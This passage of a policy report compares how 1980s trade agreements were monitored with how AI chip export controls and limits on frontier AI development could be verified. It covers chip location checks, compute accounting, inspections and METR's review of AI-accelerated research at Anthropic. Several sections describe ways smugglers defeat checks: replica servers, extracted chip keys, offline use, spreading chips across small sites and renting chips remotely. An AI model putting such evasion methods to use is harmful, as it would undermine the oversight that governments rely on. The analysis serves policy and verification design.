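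China and the United States both publish trade statistics, so anyone could follow the goods month by month. Bown (2021), in *US-China phase one tracker*, compared Chinese customs figures on imports with US Census Bureau figures on exports. The South China Morning Post reported his results for January to May 2021, when China had reached 69 percent of its target to date on Chinese data and 62 percent on American data. Some difference is normal, because import values usually include freight and insurance, and goods that leave one country in May may arrive in the other in June. Both sets of figures showed China more than 30 percent short of its target to date, so the difference did not change the conclusion that China was behind.

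For the full two years, the Congressional Research Service puts purchases at 60 percent of the commitment for goods and about 57 percent with services included. These percentages flatter the result. USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025) gives the total commitment as more than $535 billion and the shortfall as more than $217 billion. Since $200 billion of the commitment was the increase, about $335 billion was the 2017 baseline. China bought about

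535 − 217 = $318 billion

which is $17 billion less than the baseline. It had promised a large increase and in total delivered none of it.

The pandemic explains part of this. The Congressional Research Service also mentions China's efforts to find other suppliers of food and energy, and its practice of taking shipping containers back from American ports before exporters could load them. Setting the target in dollars also made it harder to interpret. If the price of oil halves, a tanker of oil counts for half as much toward the target, even if the buyer is purchasing the same amount.

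The phase-one agreement gave the United States and China 90 days to settle a dispute, after which either could take "proportionate" action, and it did not provide for a neutral judge. The United States had announced tariffs within seven months of signing the chip agreement, but USTR did not open an investigation of China's phase-one compliance until 24 October 2025, almost four years after the purchase period ended. China rejected the accusation and told Washington to "not shift blame" (Wang, 2026, *China dismisses US remarks on phase-one trade deal*). By early December 2026 USTR had not announced a finding.

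The United States proposed other tariffs in the meantime. In November 2026, The Star's *US proposes new tariffs on China a week after Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reported planned increases of 15 to 20 percent in duties on China and 13 other economies. But USTR (2026) based these on excess manufacturing capacity, not the missed purchases, so they do not count as enforcement of Phase One.

One reason for the delay may be that the United States had already used its main means of pressure, tariffs. It had put them on about $370 billion of Chinese goods before the deal, and most stayed in force. China had less to gain from better compliance than Japan had in 1987, when Japan could get new tariffs lifted by improving its conduct. New American tariffs could also lead China to retaliate, as it had in 2018.

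Phase One also contained promises that were much harder to monitor, such as a ban on pressuring foreign companies, even informally, to hand over technology. China had always denied applying such pressure. In ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, one contributor judged that the deal did not rebalance trade but did improve some Chinese policies and regulations. If that is right, the part of the agreement that was easiest to monitor was less successful than some of the parts that were hardest to monitor.

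More recently, China pledged to buy 25 million tons of American soybeans a year for three years, and $17 billion a year of other farm goods. The US government pressed China to honor its commitments in early November 2026, according to Gulf Times' *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026). Good (2026) reported in *China Nears U.S. Soybean Target as Broader Farm Pledge Looks Doubtful* that by mid-November China was close to the soybean target but unlikely to meet the one for other farm goods.

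Even a count of tons depends on the dates chosen and on whether it covers sales or shipments. Good (2026) reports in *U.S. Warns China Over Farm Trade Pledges Despite Soybean Buying* that soybean exports to China fell by a third, to only 14.5 million tons, in fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, before much of the recent buying. Still, two governments can settle such ambiguities in a paragraph of definitions. The difference between the two pledges is probably due more to government control of purchases, because state-owned companies do much of China's soybean buying and Beijing can tell them what to buy.

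### Units, prices and shares compared

The restraints on cars and the 1984 restraints on steel support the first part of the hypothesis, that counting units is easier than checking prices against costs. Both governments could count shipments independently, without examining a company's books. The price systems needed cost estimates as well as honest invoices, and the estimates went out of date or were inaccurate for some producers. Officials could simplify the work by using one price list for everyone, as they did for steel, but then a price above the list did not prove that a seller was covering its costs.

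Agreements that were easy to verify were not always obeyed. China missed purchase targets that anyone could check, while Japanese chip makers largely kept to the American price floors of 1986, which were difficult to calculate. Obeying a price floor could be profitable for the exporters, but Chinese buyers got no reward for choosing American goods over cheaper ones from elsewhere.

The other part of the hypothesis, on market shares, needs more qualification, though shares are certainly easy to dispute. According to Latham, the American car makers' association put its members' 1995 share of the Japanese market at 1.4 percent. That figure counted all vehicles sold in Japan, including trucks, buses and small cars of kinds that the American companies did not make for Japan. Without those, their American-built cars had 5 percent of the market, and all foreign cars together had just over 10 percent.

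The choice of comparison can matter as much. During a 1995 dispute over car parts, an industry committee advising the US government used American firms' average share in other developed countries, which it put at 20.41 percent, to estimate what they ought to sell in Japan. Latham lists six of the national figures, and their simple average is 18.9 percent. Without Canada and Mexico, where the American car companies had their own factories, the other four average 2.5 percent. The committee's estimate was the basis for threatened sanctions of about $6 billion.

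Like the 20 percent target for chips, Japan's steel limit was a market share, 5.8 percent of the American market, but it caused none of the same arguments about effort because it was a maximum. To stay within it, Japan only had to stop issuing certificates, and nobody needed to ask why its share was no higher. The chip figure worked in practice as a minimum, and meeting it depended on private buyers, so every rise or fall in the share raised the question of who or what had caused it.

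A minimum on imports is harder to enforce than a maximum, even when both sides agree on the numbers. Customs officers can turn away a shipment of steel that has no certificate, but they cannot make a company place an order.

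## What the record suggests for agreements on AI chips

No agreement between the United States and China limits AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models. The US government uses export controls to decide which chips Chinese customers may buy, and it relies largely on sellers to notice when a shipment is diverted. These controls still provide useful evidence of how well anyone can track AI chips. Many of their problems resemble those that officials faced when they monitored memory chips in 1986.

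### The American rules in December 2026

The United States has required licenses to sell the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but it has often changed which ones it allows. In April 2025 it halted exports of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to meet US limits, and three months later it allowed them again, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25 percent of the proceeds went to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Trump called the payment a tariff. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering license applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, subject to security and supply requirements.

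Between December 2025 and May 2026, the department licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). A House committee released the records in November and highlighted four of the Chinese companies involved. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military backing, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

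The records mark these chips "Approved, not shipped", so they do not show how many China received. Betz reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, which include the H200, to China in its latest quarter and then stopped shipping them. If the 25 percent payment applied to all of those sales, the US government's share was $600 million. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, the quarter's sales came to 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved by May. An official who counted licenses would therefore have estimated a much larger supply for China than one who counted shipments.

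Other chips reach China illegally. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded this to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, as Mollman reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). In October, authorities had arrested the owner of a California technology company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026).

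A larger case involves employees of the server maker Super Micro. Viviani (2026), in *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case*, puts its value at $2.5 billion. On 8 December prosecutors added a Chinese executive, Shuwei Sam Shao, to the indictment. They accuse Shao of diverting servers to China and of acting for Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore that used to buy chips from Nvidia. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and no court has ruled on these charges.

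The scandal has helped revive proposals for tighter controls. On the same day, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defense bill, which contains three measures on chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of Blackwell chips, Nvidia's generation after Hopper, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would make companies track the chips they export. The MATCH Act would push American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the bill would also make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to AI chips. Congress was on track to pass the package within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026),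 but as of 9 December the House had not voted.

### Four ways to find out where chips are

Outsiders can already find out a fair amount about who has AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78 percent) to the companies that owned them. The other 4.5 million are five times the number that the Commerce Department licensed for China in those six months. An untraced chip has not necessarily been smuggled, and a chip may be in the wrong country even if its owner is known. Governments have four main methods for finding the chips themselves.

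| Method | Who holds the data | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and resale records | Chip makers, server makers and distributors | Buyers with more chips than they could use | Resales that nobody reports |
| Audits of exporters and buyers | The companies, until an auditor asks | Invented customers; payments that do not match orders | Front companies with consistent papers |
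| Physical inspection | The inspectors | Missing or relocated servers | Convincing dummies; unknown sites |
| Location checks built into the chip | Whoever runs the checking system, probably the maker | Chips that answer from the wrong place or stop answering | Remote users; copied keys; chips without the function |

The maker would record each chip's serial number and first buyer, and every later owner would report any resale. Officials could then use these sales records to compare the number of chips a company has bought with the number it could run. Suppose each chip, with its share of the server and the cooling, needs 1.5 kilowatts. A 20-megawatt data center can power about 13,000 of them, so if its owner has bought 30,000, officials should ask where the rest are.

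The method fails when someone in the chain doesn't report a sale. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that, according to US authorities, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. But Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after that, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). The imports do not prove that Nvidia kept selling to Megaspeed, which may have bought the chips from distributors or server makers. Nor do they prove that the chips went on to China. They do suggest that a company can keep receiving a maker's chips after it is no longer on the maker's customer list.

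Auditors test the records against evidence that is harder to fake, such as bank payments, shipping papers and electricity bills. This works well for detecting customers that do not exist, but less well for detecting a real company that is buying for someone else, because all its papers may be genuine. Prosecutors allege that Shao used companies he owned to hide that server orders were for Megaspeed and for customers in China, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). To uncover such an arrangement, auditors have to trace the money to the final user, often in a country where they have no right to inspect financial records.

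Buyers' records can reveal a breach, but they don't show how the chips arrived. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, November 2026) describes purchases by institutions that American companies may not freely sell to.

Inspectors can check whether the servers are where the papers put them. They take the list of serial numbers for a site, choose some at random and look for those machines. If a share *f* of the servers is missing and the inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one gap is about

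1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a tenth of the servers are gone, 30 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one missing, but the chance falls to 26 percent if only one in a hundred is gone. So a small team can catch a buyer who has resold a large part of an order, but it will often miss one who has resold a little.

This arithmetic holds only if inspectors can tell when a server is missing. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly sent the real servers to China and used replicas to pass US inspections. A serial number on a server's case is therefore weak evidence that the chips are inside. Inspectors would do better to switch on each machine and have its chips perform a task that only genuine ones can do.

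Inspections would also work better unannounced. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 lists "periodic on-site audits" as one acceptable method. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the owner could prepare for a visit on a predictable date, and points to nuclear inspections as a better model. Rehman is a blogger who claims no legal expertise, but the allegation about replica servers supports the argument, since replicas take time to build and install.

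Inspectors also need to know which sites to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably find AI data centers only above about 10 megawatts. At 1.5 kilowatts a chip, a site of that size holds about 6,700 chips. If servers cost $40,000 per chip, the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would buy 62,500 chips. A buyer could spread them over ten sites, each too small for satellites to find reliably.

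### How a chip can prove its location

The fourth method needs no visit. The maker puts a secret cryptographic key in each chip. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key and returns it, and the server measures how long this took. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways. If the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than

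150 × *t* kilometers

A reply that reaches Singapore in 10 milliseconds therefore comes from within 1,500 kilometers. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometers away, so the chip is not there or on the mainland. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so tampering with the connection can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

A slow reply, for example one that takes thirty milliseconds, might mean that the chip is in China, or that it is in Malaysia on a poor connection. Adding checking servers closer to the approved data centers would settle most such cases.

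A determined smuggler could also extract the key and put it in a device that answers from Singapore while the chip is used in China. How hard that is depends on how well the maker has protected the key. It would be simpler to keep the chip offline, since it can train a model inside a closed data center without an internet connection. The checking server would then get no response, and officials would have to decide whether to suspect smuggling. If 1 percent of a million exported chips stopped responding each month, there would be 10,000 alarms a month, most of them caused by faults, repairs or storage. Location checks would therefore work best as a way to decide where to send inspectors.

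In March 2026 the SIA, the American industry group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

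Both may be right, because they may have different tasks in mind. Locating chips is fairly easy when the customer installs the software and keeps the machines online. It is much harder when the person who controls the building, the power and the network is trying to deceive the checker. Huang told the Senate in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that Nvidia has already deployed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. This is evidence that some monitoring is possible, but it does not show how well the tool would work against a skilled smuggler.

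The March version of the Chip Security Act makes location checks optional. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, and the department may choose inspections instead. The bill also requires only what is practicable with the techniques available at the time. It could therefore lead to anything from automatic checks every few minutes to a yearly visit.

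### What carries over from 1986

Some of the people involved have drawn lessons from the smuggling cases. Rehman wants random inspections, and Huang told the senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling". The parallels with 1986 below are inferences from comparing the two records.

The closest parallel between the 1980s agreements and controls on AI chips is resale through third countries. An export ban creates a price gap, much as the 1986 price floors did, because a chip that Chinese companies cannot legally buy is likely to sell in China for more than its ordinary price. Suppose a server with eight AI chips costs $320,000 and sells in China for 50% more. A smuggler would then make $160,000 on one server, before expenses, compared with a reported $50,000 for a car trunk full of DRAMs in 1986.

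Licensed sales should narrow that gap, since a company that can buy an H200 legally has little reason to pay extra for a smuggled one. That gives even people who care mainly about enforcement a reason to allow some sales, but those sales would also give China computing power that the controls are meant to deny it. An 18-month ban on Blackwell chips would instead keep their price in China high while the Commerce Department was still working out its tracking rules.

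In both cases the monitored side holds much of the data. MITI kept the price reports in 1986, and today chip makers know far more about their customers than the Commerce Department does. Huang has promised to share information with the government, but that is weaker than giving it a right to inspect.

The 1986 price floors are a possible model for such a right, because Commerce could audit the makers and use other data if they withheld their own. A comparable rule for AI chips would treat a missing chip as diverted unless the exporter or the buyer could show where it was. Honest companies would have a reason to keep good records, and a buyer could not avoid a finding of diversion by staying silent. The rule would sometimes punish a company for a lost or broken chip, so it would need an allowance for ordinary losses.

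Delay is a more serious problem now than it was in the 1980s. The Commerce Department began examining Megaspeed in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026), but prosecutors did not publicly describe its alleged role in an indictment until December 2026. The United States announced its tariffs on Japan five months after the SIA's complaint. Some of the difference is because a criminal case needs stronger proof than a trade sanction, but politics may account for more. House Democrats are asking whether Nvidia's contacts with Commerce officials influenced the inquiry, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026).

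In 1986, late data led to the wrong price floors. If officials discover a smuggled AI chip two years late, their finding may still be accurate, but the chip has been in use all that time, and no penalty can undo the training done on it. This is the best argument for location checks, which could reveal a missing chip within hours or days, even if officials then needed weeks to investigate.

Firms have less incentive to comply than they did in 1986. Obeying a price floor was often profitable, but an American company that turns away a suspicious customer loses the sale. Huang told the senators that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting" them. Even if that is true, a seller that asks its customers fewer questions will find fewer reasons to suspect them.

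In 1986 the SIA wanted close monitoring of the prices its Japanese rivals charged around the world. Forty years later, the monitoring would apply to the SIA's own members, and the SIA doubts that the technology works. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a successful lobbying effort to remove an earlier measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defense bill. The government has a similar conflict of interest, because it receives the 25 percent payment on each sale it approves.

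On the other hand, export controls are backed by criminal law, whereas MITI could mostly only make requests. Nvidia also has more to fear from lax controls since the Megaspeed affair. It has appointed a chief compliance officer, and its board has created a committee to oversee export controls. But it took these steps after years of sales and mainly under political pressure, so an agreement should not rely on a company's goodwill to detect breaches.

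Countries outside an arrangement can also obstruct it, as the European Community did with its GATT case. The current controls depend even more on other countries. The MATCH Act is meant to make allies stop sales that their own laws allow, including sales by the Dutch equipment maker ASML. China, the target of the controls, has condemned the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

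Southeast Asian countries are now in much the same position as Hong Kong and Singapore were in 1986. They host many of the data centers that American officials would want to inspect, and they profit from them. A government that had no say in the rules has little reason to let foreign inspectors in. A US–China agreement would therefore need the cooperation of countries such as Singapore and Malaysia from the start, perhaps in return for easier access to chips.

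### Where AI chips are easier to track

AI chips are easier to count than DRAMs in two ways. First, there are far fewer of them. Even MITI's reduced guideline for the spring of 1987, 111.8 million 256K DRAMs in one quarter, was more than five times the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count. Second, only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so a system of records would start with only those companies.

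Each AI chip is also worth far more than a 1980s DRAM. Nobody would have spent $100 to check a $2 DRAM, but a $100 check would add only a third of 1 percent to the cost of a $30,000 AI chip. Governments can therefore afford to track AI chips individually, whereas MITI had to rely on average prices and sample invoices.

Giving each chip its own identity would also make evidence more useful. The Hong Kong invoices of 1987 implicated only one company's agents. If an undercover buyer in China today obtained a server whose chips had readable serial numbers, the chipmaker could look up who first bought them. A few such purchases could reveal which distributors were letting chips be diverted.

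Officials would also have a simpler question to answer. In 1986 they had to decide what a chip should cost, and could disagree even when they had the same invoice. Now they would have to establish whether a chip is in Johor or Shenzhen, which doesn't depend on accounting methods. There would still be arguments about which chips are covered. Makers redesigned products to escape the 1987 tariffs, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the American limits.

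### Where they are harder

The largest gap is remote access. A Chinese developer can rent chips in another country over the internet without the chips ever moving. Senator Tim Scott told the December hearing that developers were reportedly doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Such chips would pass every location check and inspection. The 1986 price floors had a similar gap because they did not cover DRAMs inside imported computers.

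To close the gap, officials would have to monitor the chips' use as well as their location. The companies that rent out computing power know who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. A license requirement would give them a reason to check who their customers are. The requirement would catch a large Chinese company that rents under its own name, but a front company could rent chips as easily as it could buy them, and would not have to ship them. Officials would again depend on data from firms that lose business by reporting a customer.

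Existing stocks are another difficulty. Under the March version of the Chip Security Act, the requirement applies when a company exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It would not cover chips already in foreign data centers that stay with their owners or, in practice, chips already smuggled into China. Makers could add some checks to older chips through software updates, but a smuggler would refuse the update. The problem shrinks as newer chips do more work and old ones wear out, but in its first years any agreement would have to rely on declarations about chips that nobody had tracked from the factory.

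China also makes its own AI chips. Huawei's output doesn't appear in American sales or export records, just as the 1986 monitoring didn't cover Korean DRAMs. If an agreement limited each country's total stock of AI chips, Washington would need access to Chinese factories or a way to estimate their output from their purchases of equipment and materials. Beijing would want the same for American chips, and each side would worry that inspectors were collecting industrial secrets.

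The joint count of Japan's chip market that began in 1991 may be the most useful precedent, as it brought American and Japanese government figures close together. An agreement on AI chips could begin the same way. The United States would declare what American firms had shipped to China, and China would declare what had arrived and what its own factories had made. Smuggled chips would be missing from both lists, but mismatches in the legal trade would show the two governments where their records failed before they had to argue about cheating.

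## What the record suggests for limits on frontier AI systems

Chip tracking can show who can train a powerful AI model, but not what they do with their chips. An agreement on frontier AI systems, the most capable models, would have to cover how chips are used too. The United States and China had no such agreement in December 2026, although they had begun official talks on AI. Researchers have worked out in some detail how each country could check on the other, and the disputes of 1986 help show which of these proposals two governments that distrust each other could accept.

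### What an agreement could limit

The simplest limit would be on compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Governments could instead forbid models with defined dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. They could also try to slow AI-led research, in which AI systems do much of the work of developing their successors.

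The fullest draft treaty comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect.

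The treaty's limit is strict. By the draft's figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times what the treaty would allow. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on that scale.

A fixed limit also loosens over time, because better algorithms make it possible to train more capable models with the same compute. If the compute needed to reach a given ability halves every year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would produce a model as capable as one that takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP today. The 1986 price floors instead became too strict as chip costs fell. Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the thresholds, but each change would require another negotiation.

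### How inspectors could check a training limit

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking what a country declares and looking for what it has left out. Inspectors would first confirm that a company's declared models, data and code are genuine and within the rules. They would then have to rule out undeclared large-scale work, either on spare chips at known data centers or at hidden sites.

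*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method for the known sites called compute accounting. Each data center keeps a register of what its chips have done. Inspectors test the entries, add up the hours those entries cover, and check whether the remaining hours would be enough for a forbidden training run.

How hard this is depends on the limit. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A training run of 10^24 FLOP then takes

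10^24 / (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) = about 694,000 chip-hours

The 20-megawatt data center in the earlier example, with 13,000 chips, has about 114 million chip-hours a year. A forbidden run would use only 0.6 percent of them, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.4 percent to rule one out. Ordinary faults and gaps in the records could easily exceed 0.6 percent. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, a forbidden run would use 61 percent of the year's chip-hours, and inspectors could rule it out after accounting for about 40 percent. A low limit gives more protection against dangerous models, but it is much harder to verify.

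Inspectors could test an entry in the register by re-running part of the declared training. The company would save copies of the model at intervals, together with the code and data used in between. Inspectors would pick one interval, repeat the work on other computers and see whether they got the same result. They would need a data center that both countries trusted not to leak the company's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Baker and colleagues add that researchers still need ways to detect code and data designed to fool the check.

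Inspectors could also monitor the chips from outside. Baker and colleagues suggest devices that record the data passing between chips, and power meters that show how hard the chips are working. Scher and Thiergart think limiting the connections instead would be especially promising. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large updates constantly, whereas a finished model sends its users only text. The slow link would therefore let the group serve users but keep it from joining a large training run.

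Dividing training among many sites is a serious problem for all these methods. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of around 5,000 chips could train a large model together, and a government trying to cheat would probably do this. Inspectors might therefore have to monitor fairly small data centers, some too small for satellites to find reliably.

People who work on a secret project can report it no matter where its chips are. The arithmetic is the same as for random inspections. If 200 people know about a violation and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. If only 20 people know, it falls to 18 percent. Real employees would not decide independently, because a government would pick loyal ones and threaten the rest. AI-led research also makes a report less likely, since a project that needs fewer researchers has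 fewer potential whistleblowers.

| Method | What it could show | How ready it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors at declared sites | Whether the declared chips are there and stay there | Usable now, if governments allow access | Hidden sites |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Usable now | Loyal or frightened staff |
| Slow outside connections | Whether a group of chips could join a large training run | Needs minor changes to existing technology | Inspectors must have access to the site |
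| Secure processors attached to chips | Whether a chip's work matches the declaration | One version could take under two years to design and test | Tampering by a government |
| Re-running declared training | Whether the training happened as described | Needs years of work | No data center that both sides trust |
| Security features inside chips | A record of what each chip did | Has unsolved technical problems | Untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |

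Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they studied still needed years of research and development. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, likewise think governments could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. They consider whistleblower programs ready to use but are unsure how well these would work. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely mostly on people, much as Commerce relied on its visiting auditors in 1986.

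### Compute limits, capability tests and the 20 percent target

The 20 percent target caused years of argument because the Japanese government did not control the purchases that determined the result, and because the two sides read the side letter differently. A compute limit avoids most of the first problem. Training a frontier system takes thousands of expensive chips for weeks or months, and a government that knows about a training run can order the company to stop. In this respect a compute limit is closer to the ceiling on Japanese steel, which Japan could meet by issuing no more export certificates.

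Its wording could still cause disputes. Developers often train a model in several stages, start from a model that somebody else trained, or use one model to write training data for another. Each side could count only the stages that suited it, just as MITI and the American industry disagreed about whether to count IBM's chips. But negotiators could settle most of these questions in advance with definitions and worked examples, as the two governments partly did for the chip share in 1991.

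A capability test is closer to the 20 percent target. A developer decides how to train a model but cannot know exactly what the model will be able to do. The score also depends on the tester's instructions, the software tools the model can use, and the time it gets. An American team might get dangerous help from a Chinese model after a month of trying, while a Chinese team reports in good faith that the same model failed every test. According to Scher and Thiergart, the science of such evaluations is still at an early stage, so solving the security problems would not be enough to verify many important properties of a model.

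The terms of an AI agreement would also be harder to define. *The Window Before the Workarounds*, a China Focus student essay by Charlie Andrade, proposes that the two countries prohibit AI systems from revising themselves without human approval, helping design weapons of mass destruction, or carrying out cyberattacks on their own. Official bodies from both countries would jointly define "iteration", "help" and "autonomous", and engineers would agree on measurements before governments agreed on limits. That is the right order. The negotiators of 1986 did the reverse, setting a market share five years before they agreed on how to calculate it.

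Governments can make a capability rule more like a compute limit by tying it to an action. For example, they could promise that developers will run an agreed set of tests before releasing a model and withhold any model that scores above a certain level. A government can order these steps and an inspector can observe them, whereas a promise that no Chinese or American model will be dangerous concerns an outcome. The parties could still disagree about whether the tests were good enough, but they would know whether somebody had run them.

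Baker and colleagues point out that even a perfectly verified limit on compute may not make anyone safer. A small model trained with clever methods may be more dangerous than a larger one. A capability test is harder to verify than a compute limit, but it measures something closer to what people are worried about. Governments could combine them by using a compute threshold to decide which models to test.

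### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A limit on the pace of AI-led research would be the hardest to apply, as a recent attempt to measure that pace shows. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

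METR's best estimate from Anthropic's own index of test scores was that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

If two governments had promised to keep research below twice its earlier pace, one could honestly use these figures to report that Anthropic was complying, and the other that it was in breach. The two counts of the foreign share of Japan's chip market in late 1990 also differed, at 13.2 and 19 percent, but both fell short of the target. METR also had far better access than a foreign inspector could expect.

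Anthropic's own reports show how public and private accounts can differ near such a threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, it was less certain and called it "plausible" that it had exceeded that factor. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Both versions put the central estimate below two, but a reader of the public one would have been much more confident that the company was below a factor of two.

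METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and that it based this judgment on what it expected of future models rather than on what it had observed. A treaty would need to specify whether a forecast can count as a breach.

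Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know that they are missing the best evidence, but they cannot check METR's account of what it shows.

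METR's record is some reason to trust it. It has disagreed with Anthropic in public, and in May METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. But METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second expert who saw it might have reached a different view.

The Commerce Department dealt with a similar conflict in 1986 through protective orders, which let representatives of the American chip makers examine their Japanese rivals' confidential costs. A similar arrangement could work within the United States. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full report (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Such an arrangement would be much harder between the United States and China, because Chinese officials who learned how Anthropic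 had sped up its research could pass the methods to Chinese developers, and no American court could punish them.

An international inspector also could not rely on Anthropic's goodwill. METR was there because the company had invited it. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusing to cooperate as itself a violation, just as nuclear inspectors may presume that a country that keeps them out has something to hide. For AI companies, the rule would need to distinguish between hiding evidence from an inspector and keeping it out of a published report.

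### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The existing talks are at a much earlier stage than any of these proposals. President Trump and President Xi agreed on a new round of AI talks in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials saw the talks as a way to learn about China's progress and vulnerabilities. China presumably hopes to learn the same about the United States.

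After a second summit in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the dialogue had begun by 11 November.

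The United States and China published different names for the technology. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, but the English text from China's State Council, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares with the American one, uses "AI" throughout. The discrepancy is harmless in the name of a dialogue, but in a treaty banning superintelligence it could determine whether the ban covered a future technology or every chatbot.

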